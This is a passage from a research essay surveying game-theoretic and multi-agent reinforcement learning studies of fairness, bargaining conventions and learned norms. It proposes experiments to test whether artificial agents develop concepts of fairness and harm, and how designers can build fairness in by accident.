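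D'Arms and colleagues also doubted that people often face anything like the demand game, in which the players get nothing if their combined claims are too high. They concede that it might represent food that spoils during an argument, or a joint project that never starts because the partners can't agree on terms. In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) considers the game at least as important as the prisoner's dilemma for a theory of the social contract. This dispute matters less for the proposed test, because an experimenter can build an environment in which failed bargaining wastes the prize.

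### Bargaining with neighbours

A better explanation for why players who make the same claim would meet each other is that players often deal with the same few neighbours and copy them. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played the ten-unit game with the eight players around it. Each player then adopted the claim of its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than it had. Players did not choose partners or recognise types.

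Equal division took over in more than 99.5 percent of runs, after about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. Every run that failed began with fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players claiming half. When the researchers gave each player eight new random partners in every generation, equal division took over in only about 68 percent of runs. The advantage therefore came from fixed neighbours. Changing how players imitated each other made almost no difference.

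The reason is the difference in earnings near the border between a block of 5s and a block of 4s and 6s. A player just behind the border on the fair side has eight neighbours who claim 5, and earns 40. A 6 at the border earns nothing from its three neighbours who claim 5, so it earns at most 30, even if its other five neighbours all claim 4. No fair player has a reason to copy the 6, but players on the other side have a reason to copy the 5s, so the fair block grows.

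A 9 surrounded by 1s can do better for a while. It earns 45 and its neighbours copy it, but then the 9s are next to each other and earn almost nothing. The 5s soon regain the territory they lost and keep spreading. Alexander and Skyrms conclude that justice, in the sense of equal division, is contagious. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, a related technical report, proves that populations on a grid reach equal division under certain conditions.

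This is a strong result for creatures that imitate, but it is less clear that it applies to agents that learn only from their own rewards, as in the proposed test. If its neighbours all claim 4, such an agent learns to claim 6 rather than copy them. D'Arms and colleagues make the same point about rational players, who have a reason to match the people around them only if most of those people already claim half. Fixed neighbours may still help agents that learn from reward, because each can learn what its own partners will accept, but the grid experiment doesn't test this.

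### Groups with visible labels

Equal division has an advantage among strangers partly because they can't tell who should claim more. If one player claims 7 and the other 3, nothing is wasted, but identical players can't coordinate on who claims which. In a stable mix of players who claim 3 and players who claim 7, everyone earns an average of only 3. If the players belong to two visibly different groups, they can coordinate by having one group always claim 7 from the other, which always claims 3. The average then rises to 5, the same as under equal division.

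In the earlier food-patch example, arriving first was the same kind of signal, but each agent was first half the time, so the rule treated them equally in the long run. Group membership doesn't change between meetings, so the same agents lose every time.

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) showed how such a rule can arise among agents that learn. Its agents claim 30, 50 or 70 percent of a pie. Each remembers what its last few opponents claimed, assumes that the next one will behave like them, and makes the claim that would earn the most on average. Occasionally it makes a random claim instead.

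Without labels, many populations quickly settled on 50. Others got stuck in what the researchers call a fractious state, with agents claiming either 30 or 70. An agent that has never met a claim of 50 has no reason to make one, because any opponent whose claim leaves room for 50 has claimed 30, which also leaves room for 70. In one population of 100 agents with a memory of ten meetings, this state lasted more than a billion periods, although agents averaged only about a quarter of the pie per meeting.

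Young's long-run theorem also applies to this model, so equal division is still the stochastically stable state. But the expected wait to reach it grows exponentially with the length of memory and the number of agents. With only ten agents, each choosing at random 10 percent of the time and remembering 13 meetings, the average wait exceeded 100,000 periods.

The researchers then gave half of 100 agents a dark label and half a light one. The labels had no effect on ability or payoffs, but agents could remember how each group had behaved and respond accordingly. Different random starting points led to very different societies:

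| Within groups | Between groups |
|---|---|
| Equal division | Equal division |
| Equal among dark agents, fractious among light ones | Roughly equal division |
| Equal division | Dark agents claim 70, light agents claim 30 |
| Equal among dark agents, fractious among light ones | Dark agents dominate |

The unequal arrangements appeared within 225 and 260 periods. Once light agents expect dark agents to claim 70, their best response is to claim 30, which confirms what dark agents expect. In the last case, the dominant agents cooperate among themselves while the others fight over what is left. Axtell and colleagues didn't measure how long populations take to escape that arrangement because escapes were too rare, even in small populations.

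Cailin O'Connor generalised this result in her 2019 book, *The Origins of Unfairness*. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, summarises the argument using claims of 3, 5 and 7. A population without groups has one efficient stable state, in which everyone claims 5. If there are two groups, dealings between them have three such states. In one, both groups claim 5. In the other two, which are discriminatory, one group claims 7 and the other claims 3. Neither group needs to be stronger or to dislike the other, and the two can start out identical. No individual in the group claiming 3 can do better alone, because claiming 5 against a 7 yields nothing.

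In lecture slides on the same work, O'Connor (2025) lists three conditions for this kind of unfairness: social categories, behaviour that depends on them, and learning. She argues that inequity is the more likely outcome when all three are present. But she also reports that two groups in Axtell and colleagues' model reached the fair outcome most often, which is some reason for caution about her claim. The frequency of discrimination therefore depends on how agents learn. It is much better established that discrimination can arise where there was none, because many models with different assumptions have produced it.

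O'Connor finds the same effect in the division of labour. If two people need to do complementary jobs and one job is better, a group label can determine who gets it. An experimenter running the proposed test should therefore be careful about giving agents colours or fixed starting positions, because even a harmless-looking marker could determine whether the agents have any use for a concept of equal shares.

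### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, only the proposer makes a claim, by offering the responder part of ten units. They divide the units as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who cares only about their own payoff should accept 1 unit, because the alternative is 0. A proposer who knows this should offer 1 and keep 9. Human proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and human responders often refuse very low offers.

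Evolution doesn't always favour the tiny offer either. Suppose proposers offer either 5 or 1, and a share q of responders refuse an offer of 1. Offering 5 earns 5, and offering 1 earns 9 × (1 − q). The fair offer is better when

5 > 9 × (1 − q), or q > 4/9.

A responder loses 1 unit each time it refuses a low offer. But if q is above 4/9, low offers become rare, so responders who refuse them soon lose almost nothing. The population can then settle on fair offers before the responders who enforce them have disappeared.

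This leaves responders who refuse low offers vulnerable to a slow decline, since they still lose something whenever they get one. In *Learning to be Imperfect* (1995), Gale, Binmore and Samuelson showed that random variation can sustain them. Responders lose little by making the wrong decision about a low offer, while proposers lose a lot if they are refused, so responders should behave more randomly than proposers. If they do, enough of them keep refusing low offers to prevent the tiny offer from taking over.

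Rand and colleagues (2013) found that fair offers can also evolve in a model where players misjudge how well others are doing. In both cases, responders lose money by refusing an offer, and fairness survives because selection against those who refuse is weak or noisy.

Reputation gives responders an incentive to refuse low offers. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) let proposers find out how responders had behaved in the past, and fair offers evolved because responders with a record of refusing low offers received better ones. For example, suppose a proposer learns the responder's record with probability w, offers 5 to a known refuser and offers 1 otherwise. A refuser earns 5w on average and a responder who accepts everything earns 1, so refusing is worthwhile when w is above 1/5. Proposers therefore have a reason to represent the lowest offer each responder will accept, but they don't need to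 represent whether an offer is fair.

A 2016 review by Debove and colleagues sorted 36 models of fairness in the ultimatum game into six groups by mechanism: noise, reputation, alternating roles, spite, spatial structure and empathy. Because fair offers can arise in so many ways, we can infer little about what is happening inside agents from the fact that they make fair offers.

### Agents that learn to bargain

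Most of these models select among fixed strategies. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes recent studies in which fairness emerges among Q-learning agents playing the ultimatum game, without reputation or any other outside mechanism. Agents became fairer when they gave more weight to past experience and to future rewards. However, the agents in one of these studies were placed on a grid, so spatial structure may have helped.

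In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, by contrast, proposers stopped making low offers only once the agents' added reward for fairness had enough weight. Whether Q-learners become fair on their own evidently depends on how the experimenter sets up the learning.

In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell had pairs of agents play the demand game 50 times. The possible claims were 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Each agent began with random beliefs about its partner, updated them by counting the partner's claims, and always made the claim with the highest expected value. Two selfish agents reached equal division in about 82 percent of runs, after six rounds on average. Nearly all the other runs ended with one agent getting 7.5 and the other 2.5.

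Equal division is common here partly because of which claims the agents can make. An agent that thinks its opponent is equally likely to make any of the three claims expects 2.5 from the low claim, 3.33 from the middle one and 2.5 from the high one, so it claims half. With claims of 4, 5 and 6, the same agent would expect 4, 3.33 and 2, and would claim 4. An experimenter could therefore make equal division more or less common by changing the available claims, without changing the agents.

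Torsell also paired selfish agents with inequity-averse ones. Over 50 rounds, the inequity-averse agents averaged 236 units against the selfish agents' 223, because they rarely gave in to a high claim. Pairs of inequity-averse agents also reached agreement sooner than pairs of selfish agents. In a population where agents reproduce according to their earnings, the preference for equality would take over. The reverse happened in Clean Up, where the cleaning done by Wang and colleagues' caring agents fed others who did none. A dislike of inequality lowers an agent's earnings when others can exploit it, but in bargaining it commits the agent to refusing bad deals.

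The order of play can matter as well. Suppose two agents take turns to propose a division, and each refusal multiplies the value of what remains by δ. If the proposer's share is s, the other agent could refuse and get that share one step later, when it is worth δs. The proposer has to offer at least this much, so

s = 1 − δs, or s = 1/(1 + δ).

The agent that proposes first gets 67 percent if δ is 0.5, but only 53 percent if it is 0.9. As δ approaches 1, the division becomes equal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that δ is the discount factor of reinforcement learning, and that further training will not remove the first proposer's advantage. The experimenter therefore largely determines the division by choosing how patient the agents are.

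When agents differ, it may be unclear what an equal division would be. The paper compares two standard solutions for a case in which one agent values its share x at x and the other, risk-averse agent values its share at √(1 − x). Nash's solution maximises the product of the two values and gives the first agent 67 percent. The other solution equalises their values relative to the most each could have had, and gives the first agent 62 percent. Both follow from reasonable axioms, and neither divides the units equally. This fits Curry's view that fair divisions follow bargaining power, but a researcher would have to decide in advance which quantity a fairness variable should track.

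### Equal claims without a concept of equality

An experimenter who wants equal division to emerge from ordinary rewards should use agents of equal power and patience, without visible labels. Equal division is then an attractor in the demand game, regardless of how players are matched. It becomes nearly the only attractor when players mostly meet others who make the same claim, as happens when they copy fixed neighbours. Populations can instead settle on wasteful mixes of high and low claims when players meet at random, or on discrimination when groups are labelled. Discrimination wastes nothing and can be as hard to dislodge as equal division.

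None of the players in these models has a concept of fairness. A player who always claims 5 out of 10 needs only the number 5. Axtell and colleagues' agents predict the next claim from a list of past claims, and would do so in the same way in an equal society or a divided one. D'Arms and colleagues say they have substantial doubts about how a tendency to claim half relates to a concept of justice, but they set these aside to examine whether Skyrms's model adequately explains the behaviour.

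A neural network could also learn to claim 5 without representing equality. Varying the size of the prize would prevent it from memorising a number, but it might still represent only what its partner is likely to claim. In a population that always divides equally, the partner's expected claim is always an equal share, so a probe can't show which of the two the network represents.

In populations with classes, the partner's expected claim can differ from the equal share. An experimenter could train identical networks in several labelled populations, some of which settle on equal division and others on a 70–30 split, and then look for both variables in each. The partner's expected claim should appear in all of them, because agents need it to bargain well. If a variable for the equal share appeared only in the egalitarian populations, it would look like a product of their convention. If it also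 appeared in agents that had always divided 70–30, and their networks used it, that would be much better evidence that bargaining itself leads to a concept of equality.

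## Learned norms, punishment and the difference between morality and convention

In the divided societies that Axtell and colleagues simulated, the 70–30 split lasts without enforcement because an agent that departs from it earns less. People also maintain rules by punishing those who break them, and an agent that lives among punishers has a good reason to learn what they punish. But a group can punish hitting and bad table manners in the same way, so an agent that has learned only which acts get punished has a concept of what is forbidden but perhaps not of what is morally wrong.

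### Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

From the mid-1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his followers studied whether children can tell the two apart. They described an act, such as hitting a classmate or breaking a rule about dress, and asked four kinds of question:

- Is it wrong, and how serious is it?
- Would it still be wrong if the teacher said the school had no rule against it?
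- Would it be wrong in other places?
- Why is it wrong?

*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) summarises the results of earlier studies. From about age three and a half, people tended to say that an act like hitting was serious, and wrong everywhere, even if a teacher allowed it, because it hurt someone. They tended to see breaking a dress rule as less serious, and acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Psychologists call this the moral–conventional distinction, between acts that are wrong whatever the rules say and acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them. Researchers found the same pattern in many countries and in autistic children, but not in psychopaths.

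Different explanations of the pattern lead to different expectations about artificial agents. Turiel thinks children construct the distinction from their dealings with other people, in which case agents that start from random weights might construct it too. Some philosophers argue that the distinction is innate, because it appears so early and so widely. Shaun Nichols thinks people learn the rules but have innate emotional reactions to certain consequences, and that these reactions make some rules feel moral. If either of the last two accounts is right, agents without the innate traits it describes may never draw the distinction.

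Critics have questioned whether the pattern is as regular as Turiel's followers believe. People seem to treat some harmless acts as moral wrongs. In traditional Arab villages in Israel, for example, children judged calling a teacher by his first name much as other children judge hitting. Kelly and colleagues looked instead for harmful acts that people treat as matters of convention. Earlier researchers had asked only about schoolyard offences such as pulling hair, including in interviews with psychopathic murderers in prison. Kelly and colleagues gave 1,635 adults a wider range of cases online and asked whether each act was OK, with and without a rule against it.

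| Harmful act | Said it was OK despite a prohibition | Said it was OK without one |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in military training | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Authority made a large difference in some of these cases, which it should not do if every harmful act is wrong regardless of the rules. But in four of the six cases, most people still condemned the act when nothing prohibited it. Several cases also involved punishment or training. The pupil had repeatedly hit other children, and the military trainees were being prepared for interrogation by an enemy. People may believe that an authority can permit punishing an offender but not hurting an innocent person. This is roughly what we would expect from Curry and colleagues' theory, which predicts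 that people will approve of punishment.

So the human distinction is less clear-cut than Turiel supposed, but his question about the teacher is still a good way to test whether an artificial agent's objection to an act depends on the rule. An experimenter can run the same test without words by removing the punishment.

### A pointless rule that helps a group

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied whether a group can benefit from "silly rules", which are rules, such as dress codes, that have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Every human society has many of them.

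Eight agents at a time moved around a small two-dimensional world and ate berries of 24 colours, which were so plentiful that the agents didn't have to compete for them. Each berry was worth 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of later berries to 1 point each. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the drop.

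Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. If a rule prohibited a colour, an agent that ate a berry of that colour became marked, and looked different to everyone but itself. Hitting a marked agent removed the mark and gave the punisher 35 points, a net gain of 15. That was nearly as much as an agent got from eating four berries, but each such punishment lowered the group's total by 20 points.

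The researchers trained separate populations of 12 networks under three conditions.

| Condition | Taboo berries | Poisoning | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Never declined | Lowest in the long run |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | Declined | Higher |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | Declined faster and further | Highest for a period in the middle of training |

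The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was a taboo, they first learned to punish marked agents and then learned to avoid what got them marked. Punishment soon after eating a berry is much easier to learn from than a poison that acts 100 steps later.

The taboo on a harmless berry helped because punishing is the same skill whichever taboo berry the target has eaten. With two taboo berries, more agents were marked early in training, so agents got more practice at punishing them. Punishment became reliable sooner, and agents then learned faster to avoid both berries, including the poisonous one. Among populations with only the rule against the poisonous berry, those that punished more in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The same correlation was weaker, and not statistically significant, in populations with both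 rules.

The group's gain from the silly rule was temporary and statistically clear in only two of the ten training periods. It also depended on the environment. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier report on the experiment, Köster and colleagues varied the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison acted. The silly rule tended to help more with more players or when the poison was harder to identify, but not consistently.

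The experiment provides little evidence that agents form moral concepts. An agent that breaks either taboo risks the same 35-point penalty, and nothing requires it to represent the two berries differently. Agents that punish need to represent even less, because they can recognise a marked agent by its colour without knowing what it did. The researchers also chose the taboos and rewarded the agents for enforcing them, so the experiment shows how agents learn to follow and enforce rules, but not how they come to have them.

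The important rule is not a moral rule in Turiel's sense either, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. If an agent did learn to treat pink berries differently for their own sake, that would be prudence, like avoiding toadstools.

### Agents that learn what their group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, did not set the content of the rules in advance. Agents in their experiment sanctioned one another by zapping. Every agent could see a public record of who could have zapped whom, what the scene looked like and whether the zap happened. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a separate network that estimates the probability that the group would punish what is happening in a scene.

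The agents also had a built-in motive to punish as the group does. Whenever an agent zapped another, its reward changed by

+α if its classifier put the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more, and −β if it put it lower.

In most of the experiments, β was twice α. Agents also received their ordinary rewards, so they had a reason to avoid behaviour that got them zapped.

In one game, sixteen agents shared a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster as it took up more of the field, so the group did best by planting a single colour. But planting took time that an agent could have spent eating. Half the agents got double the reward from red berries, and the other half got double from green. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and tended to turn grey when it ate, so others could usually spot those who ate without planting.

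Small accidents early in training grew into norms. If agents happened to zap planters of one colour slightly more often, the classifiers learned this pattern, and the agents then zapped those planters more. On average, one colour came to fill more than half of the field, and agents earned more reward than ordinary learners did, even after subtracting what they lost when punished. They zapped each other at least as often as ordinary learners did, but for different behaviour.

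Some groups settled on blue, although it was no agent's favourite. A red field would have given half of the agents twice as much reward per berry without reducing the other half's reward. Agents in the blue groups still punished departures from blue. This resembles the arbitrary conventions that arise in bargaining populations, except that here the agents enforce the convention.

The game also contains a less arbitrary norm, against eating without planting. Agents were zapped more for this than for planting the dominant colour. Everyone's harvest depends on somebody planting, so this norm would be useful whichever colour the group had chosen, but the norm against planting red is useful only in a group that has settled on another colour. Once a group has settled on blue, planting red does slow the growth of everyone's berries, so breaking a convention can cause real harm, as driving on the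 wrong side of the road does. The classifier puts both offences on one scale, the probability of disapproval, so these agents have a built-in variable for what is forbidden.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because with continued training the group's rewards rose sharply and then fell. They aren't sure why, but suggest that once agents stop doing something, the classifiers receive no more examples of it being punished and stop classifying it as forbidden. If so, any concept that depends on punishment alone would have this weakness, because successful enforcement removes the evidence for the rule.

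### A fairness principle in the reward

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), at the University of Bristol, worry that agents which learn norms from what others do will copy bad practices along with good ones. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, they therefore gave their agents, named RAWL·E, the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which is to make the position of the worst-off as good as possible.

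Four agents gathered berries to stay alive and could throw them to each other. In one version, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments produced more than others. A RAWL·E agent received an extra 0.4 points when it improved the position of the worst-off agent, and lost 0.4 when it could have done so but did not. The researchers counted an if–then rule as a norm once 90 percent of agents had adopted it. One such norm was that a healthy agent with some berries to spare throws a berry if a neighbour is doing badly.

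Such sharing norms were more common among RAWL·E agents than among ordinary learners. In the allotments, RAWL·E agents had lower average inequality in well-being (0.10 versus 0.20 on the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality), higher well-being for the worst-off agent (10.82 versus 7.18) and higher total well-being (59.80 versus 51.50). They did not eat significantly more berries, so the gain came largely from how they shared and stored them.

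The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the principle. Both kinds of agent earned 0.5 points for throwing a berry, but RAWL·E agents earned only 0.8 for finding or eating one, while the others earned 1. Sharing was therefore more attractive to RAWL·E agents even without maximin. Still, the content of their norms clearly depended on what the designers rewarded, and the agents did not discover for themselves that the worst-off matter.

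### Morality and convention as one kind of learning

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, who worked on both the silly-rule and the public-sanction experiments, has since developed a general theory of human norms that fits both experiments well. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that people learn what is appropriate in each situation, and that moral rules are part of this learning. They call a behaviour normative when a widespread and customary pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. In their view, calling something immoral is itself a sanction, and it signals that the community disapproves and that the norm is important and applies widely.

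The theory has to explain why some norms feel as if they would hold whatever anyone said. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they follow automatically and often can't put into words. When the two conflict in private, people usually follow the implicit one. They therefore experience their most ingrained norms as unconditional. For example, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that many people are sure it is wrong to eat one's dead pet dog but can't explain why. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to an implicit norm that conflicts with an explicit norm the same people accept, which is that harmless acts are permissible.

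Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, add that people can't reliably tell important rules from silly ones, because breaking either brings the same kind of punishment. They also decline to assume that rational agents would eventually agree on a single ethics, which is roughly what davidad expects of independent minds. They consider that cross-cultural evidence has already rebutted Turiel's account, though Kelly and colleagues said their own study gave only preliminary grounds for scepticism.

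Research on how children enforce norms gives the theory some support. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much early enforcement needs no special moral faculty. It proposes that familiar behaviour feels good to watch and unfamiliar behaviour feels bad, so people are friendlier to those who behave as expected. A response based on familiarity alone would not distinguish hitting from a breach of etiquette.

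However, people learn from more than sanctions. A child who is hit cries regardless of whether a teacher is watching or what the school rules say. When a child wears the wrong shirt, nothing follows unless somebody objects. Because harm has effects that don't depend on the rule, a learner that predicts what happens next has a reason to represent harm separately from rule-breaking. Some of the evidence from children is also hard to explain with the theory of appropriateness. Most pupils practise not talking out of turn every day, and teachers regularly correct those who forget. If ingrained norms feel unconditional, this one should, yet children usually say that whether talking out of turn is wrong depends on the teacher.

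Leibo and colleagues could answer that adults speak quite differently about hitting than about talking out of turn, and that children learn the difference from them. They also leave open whether every lasting society needs norms that limit harm. Human evidence can't easily show whether children learn the difference this way, because nobody can raise children among adults who treat the two offences identically, but experimenters can train artificial agents under those conditions.

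### Lifting the sanctions

The experiment would train agents to avoid a harmful act and a harmless one under identical punishment, then end the punishment and see whether the agents still treat the acts alike. It could work as follows:

1. Give the agents several acts that benefit whoever performs them equally. Some take points from a neighbour and some affect nobody else.
2. Forbid some acts of each kind, and punish all the forbidden ones with the same penalty, probability and delay. Leave the others unpunished for comparison.
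3. Train the agents until they avoid the forbidden acts.
4. Lift the sanctions, and make it possible for the agents to find out that this has happened.
5. Measure how often they now perform each act, and probe their networks for two variables, the expected punishment and the neighbour's loss.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests a suitable measure for behaviour, which is how strongly compliance depends on outside reward. In this experiment, it would be

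dependence on sanctions = P(avoids the act | sanctions) − P(avoids the act | no sanctions).

Suppose agents avoid both forbidden acts 95 percent of the time during training. If they later avoid the harmful act 90 percent of the time and the harmless one 30 percent, the dependence is 0.05 for the harmful act and 0.65 for the harmless one. This pattern would parallel the children's answers about the teacher.

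The fourth step matters because an agent that never performs an act can't discover that it has become safe. In the berry world, an agent loses very little by avoiding one colour out of 24, so agents might keep to a taboo long after anyone enforced it. To prevent this, the experimenter could train agents with a visible signal that shows which acts the group is punishing in each episode. Once the agents had learned to use the signal, the experimenter could use it to show for the first time that the acts in question were allowed. This test is closer to Turiel's question, which children answer without having to relearn anything.

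Selfish agents have no obvious reason to spare a neighbour when nobody punishes them, so both acts will probably return. If victims can retaliate, the harmful act may stay rare, but retaliation is itself a sanction. The experimenter should therefore run the test both with and without retaliation, and rely heavily on the probes.

| After the sanctions end | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both acts return, and the networks encode only expected punishment | The agents had a concept of the forbidden and none of harm |
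| Both acts return, but the networks still encode the neighbour's loss | The agents represent harm but are not moved by it |
| The harmful act stays rare only if victims can retaliate | Prudence |
| The harmful act stays rare even if victims cannot retaliate | Something like the moral–conventional distinction |

Like a probe for unfairness, a probe for harm should work on cases that look different from those used to train it. It should also work on harmful acts that the group never punished, since a variable that appeared only for forbidden acts might represent punishment more than harm.

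Köster et al., Vinitsky et al. and Woodgate et al. did not run this experiment. Vinitsky et al.'s agents would be poorly suited to it because their frozen classifiers would keep predicting disapproval after the group had stopped punishing. In RAWL·E agents, the sanction is part of the agent's own reward, so removing it would also remove the fairness principle.

Köster and colleagues came closest to testing whether agents distinguish morality from convention. They took agents from different stages of training and placed each one alone in a room with a single berry for up to 30 steps, with learning switched off. Agents trained with both taboos avoided the poisonous berry and the harmless one, although nobody was there to punish them. Habit is a simpler explanation than conscience, because the agents had no sign that the rules had changed and could not learn from what happened in the room. Neither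 berry harmed anyone else, so a real test would need a poison that hurts a neighbour instead of the eater, and acts quickly enough for the agents to connect the harm with eating the berry.

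## How a designer can put fairness in without meaning to

If researchers ran the proposed test and found a fairness variable, they would still have to ask where it came from. An explicit reward for fairness is easy to spot in the code. Other design choices, such as giving every agent the same abilities or running them all on one network, can have a similar effect but look like routine engineering.

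### Equal abilities, equal shares

Suppose two agents compete for 100 apples, and each eats as fast as it can. If they are equally fast, each gets about 50. An observer would see an equal division, although neither agent paid attention to the other. The symmetry also makes the division easy to encode, because a single number, the amount an agent usually gets, matches the fair share.

The experimenter can fix this by making the agents unequal. If one agent is twice as fast and neither cares about the other, the faster one should get about 67 of the 100 apples. If it regularly stopped at 50, symmetry could not be the reason. The experimenter should vary speed, the value of food and starting position separately.

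### Three pursuers and one network

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) show in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* how much equality a designer can get from symmetry alone. They imposed symmetry to make teams fair, but many researchers run all their agents on one network just to save computation, and may introduce a similar symmetry without meaning to.

In their game, three pursuers chase an evader that follows a fixed rule of heading for the widest gap between them. The pursuers earn 50 points for a capture and lose 0.1 for every step without one. The evader's speed is always 1, while Grupen and colleagues lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4 during training and treated that speed as a measure of skill. Above 1, a pursuer can catch the evader alone, but at 1 or below the pursuers have to work together.

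When pursuers earned points only for their own captures, their success fell quickly once their speed dropped to 1. When they shared the reward, they kept catching the evader down to a speed of 0.5. Although nobody had assigned them roles, one pursuer made most of the captures while the other two herded the evader towards it.

A shared reward therefore doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, but it can produce a false positive. It makes a partner's success part of the agent's own reward, so a probe meant to detect the partner's gains may be detecting only the agent's own. Experimenters can control for this by rewarding each agent separately and checking for less obvious links between their rewards. For example, if an episode ends for everyone as soon as one agent starves, every agent has a selfish reason to keep the others fed.

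To make the captures fair, the researchers gave all three pursuers identical weights. Let *s* be the positions of everyone in the game, π the rule that turns positions into the pursuers' actions, and σ an operation that swaps pursuers. With identical weights, swapping the pursuers' positions just swaps their actions:

π(σ · s) = σ · π(s)

A policy with this property is called *equivariant*. Suppose the pursuers also have the same abilities, and any starting arrangement is as likely as the same arrangement with the pursuers swapped. Then for every chase in which one pursuer makes a capture, there is an equally likely chase in which another pursuer makes the same capture, so the three must do equally well on average. This is true whatever the network has learned, so three copies of an untrained network would be just as fair.

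Grupen and colleagues measure fairness by the mutual information between rewards and identities, which is zero when knowing which pursuer is which doesn't help predict who gets the reward. In practice, they compare the entropy of the captures, a measure of how evenly they are spread, with its value for a perfectly even spread. If one pursuer made 80 percent of captures and the others 10 percent each, the gap would be

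log₂ 3 − 0.92 ≈ 0.66 bits.

Teams can get a good fairness score without anything one would call fairness. A hand-written rule that sends each pursuer straight at the evader scores well, although it involves no coordination. The researchers acknowledge that a team too slow to catch anything also scores well. Pursuers with separate rewards became less fair at speeds between 0.9 and 0.6 because of a failure of learning rather than greed. By then only one of them was still catching the evader, and the others, which never got a reward, had gradually lost the ability to chase it.

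Identical weights were costly for slow teams. Below a speed of 0.9, success fell much faster than it did for unconstrained teams, because pursuers with the same policy can't divide into herders and a capturer. Grupen and colleagues also tried a softer method that let each pursuer keep its own network but penalised differences in heading:

penalty = λ × average of [1 − cos(difference in heading)]

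With this method, fairness reduced the team's success little or not at all at speeds of 0.8 and above. Below 0.8, success dropped quickly when λ was large. Values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5 preserved success down to a speed of about 0.7, with slightly less fairness, while a λ of 1 made the team perform worse than it did with identical weights.

Equality therefore takes little to achieve when a task is easy, so finding it there reveals little about the agents. It would be more informative in a task where unequal roles earn more reward, provided the agents had separate networks that started from different random weights. Separate networks also keep the researcher from counting one finding several times. If eight agents run on one network and all have a fairness variable, the researcher has found it only once.

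### Choosing worlds, settings and labels

An experimenter who hopes to see cooperation will naturally choose a world in which agents gain by cooperating. Such worlds may be rare. A symmetric game with two players and two actions has four payoffs, which can be ranked in 24 ways if there are no ties. Two of these rankings make it a prisoner's dilemma, one for each choice of which action to call "cooperate". If all rankings were equally likely, one game in twelve would be a prisoner's dilemma.

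Experimenters can legitimately use dilemmas, because the argument from cooperation predicts moral concepts only where agents face problems that cooperation would solve. But a claim that almost any group of agents would form these concepts also depends on how common such problems are. To test it, the experimenter should specify a range of worlds in advance, sample from it at random and report every result. The range should include worlds where agents gain nothing by cooperating. If a fairness variable appeared just as often in those worlds, cooperation would not explain it.

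Choosing training settings creates a similar problem. Suppose a setting with no real tendency to produce a fairness variable has a 5 percent chance of seeming to produce one. A researcher who tries 20 such settings has a 64 percent chance of at least one apparent success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Choosing when to stop training has the same effect. Grupen and colleagues adjusted λ by hand, which is sensible for building a fair team, but in the proposed test it would mean selecting for the result. Researchers could instead choose the settings that make a lone agent best at finding food, then keep those settings fixed while training new populations.

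Labels can mislead even if the training didn't build in fairness. A researcher may call a unit a fairness unit because it is active during equal divisions, when it actually responds to the absence of a nearby competitor. People also disagree about what counts as fairness, as Curry and colleagues' coders did when they first read the ethnographies. Researchers should define fairness by a formula before training and test rival definitions alongside it. They could also ask people who don't know the hypothesis to describe the situations that activate the unit most strongly.

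### Agents that have read about morality

No control of this kind can fix a test whose agents are language models. Zhou and colleagues built their hunter-gatherer simulation from a decision-making system called MoRE and an environment called Social-Evol. Each run began with eight agents, two from each of four moral types. Universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who reciprocate, kin-focused agents help relatives, and selfish agents help nobody. The agents could gather plants, hunt, share, talk, rob, fight and reproduce, and children inherited their parent's type. The table shows how many runs still had living members of each type after 80 steps.

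| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

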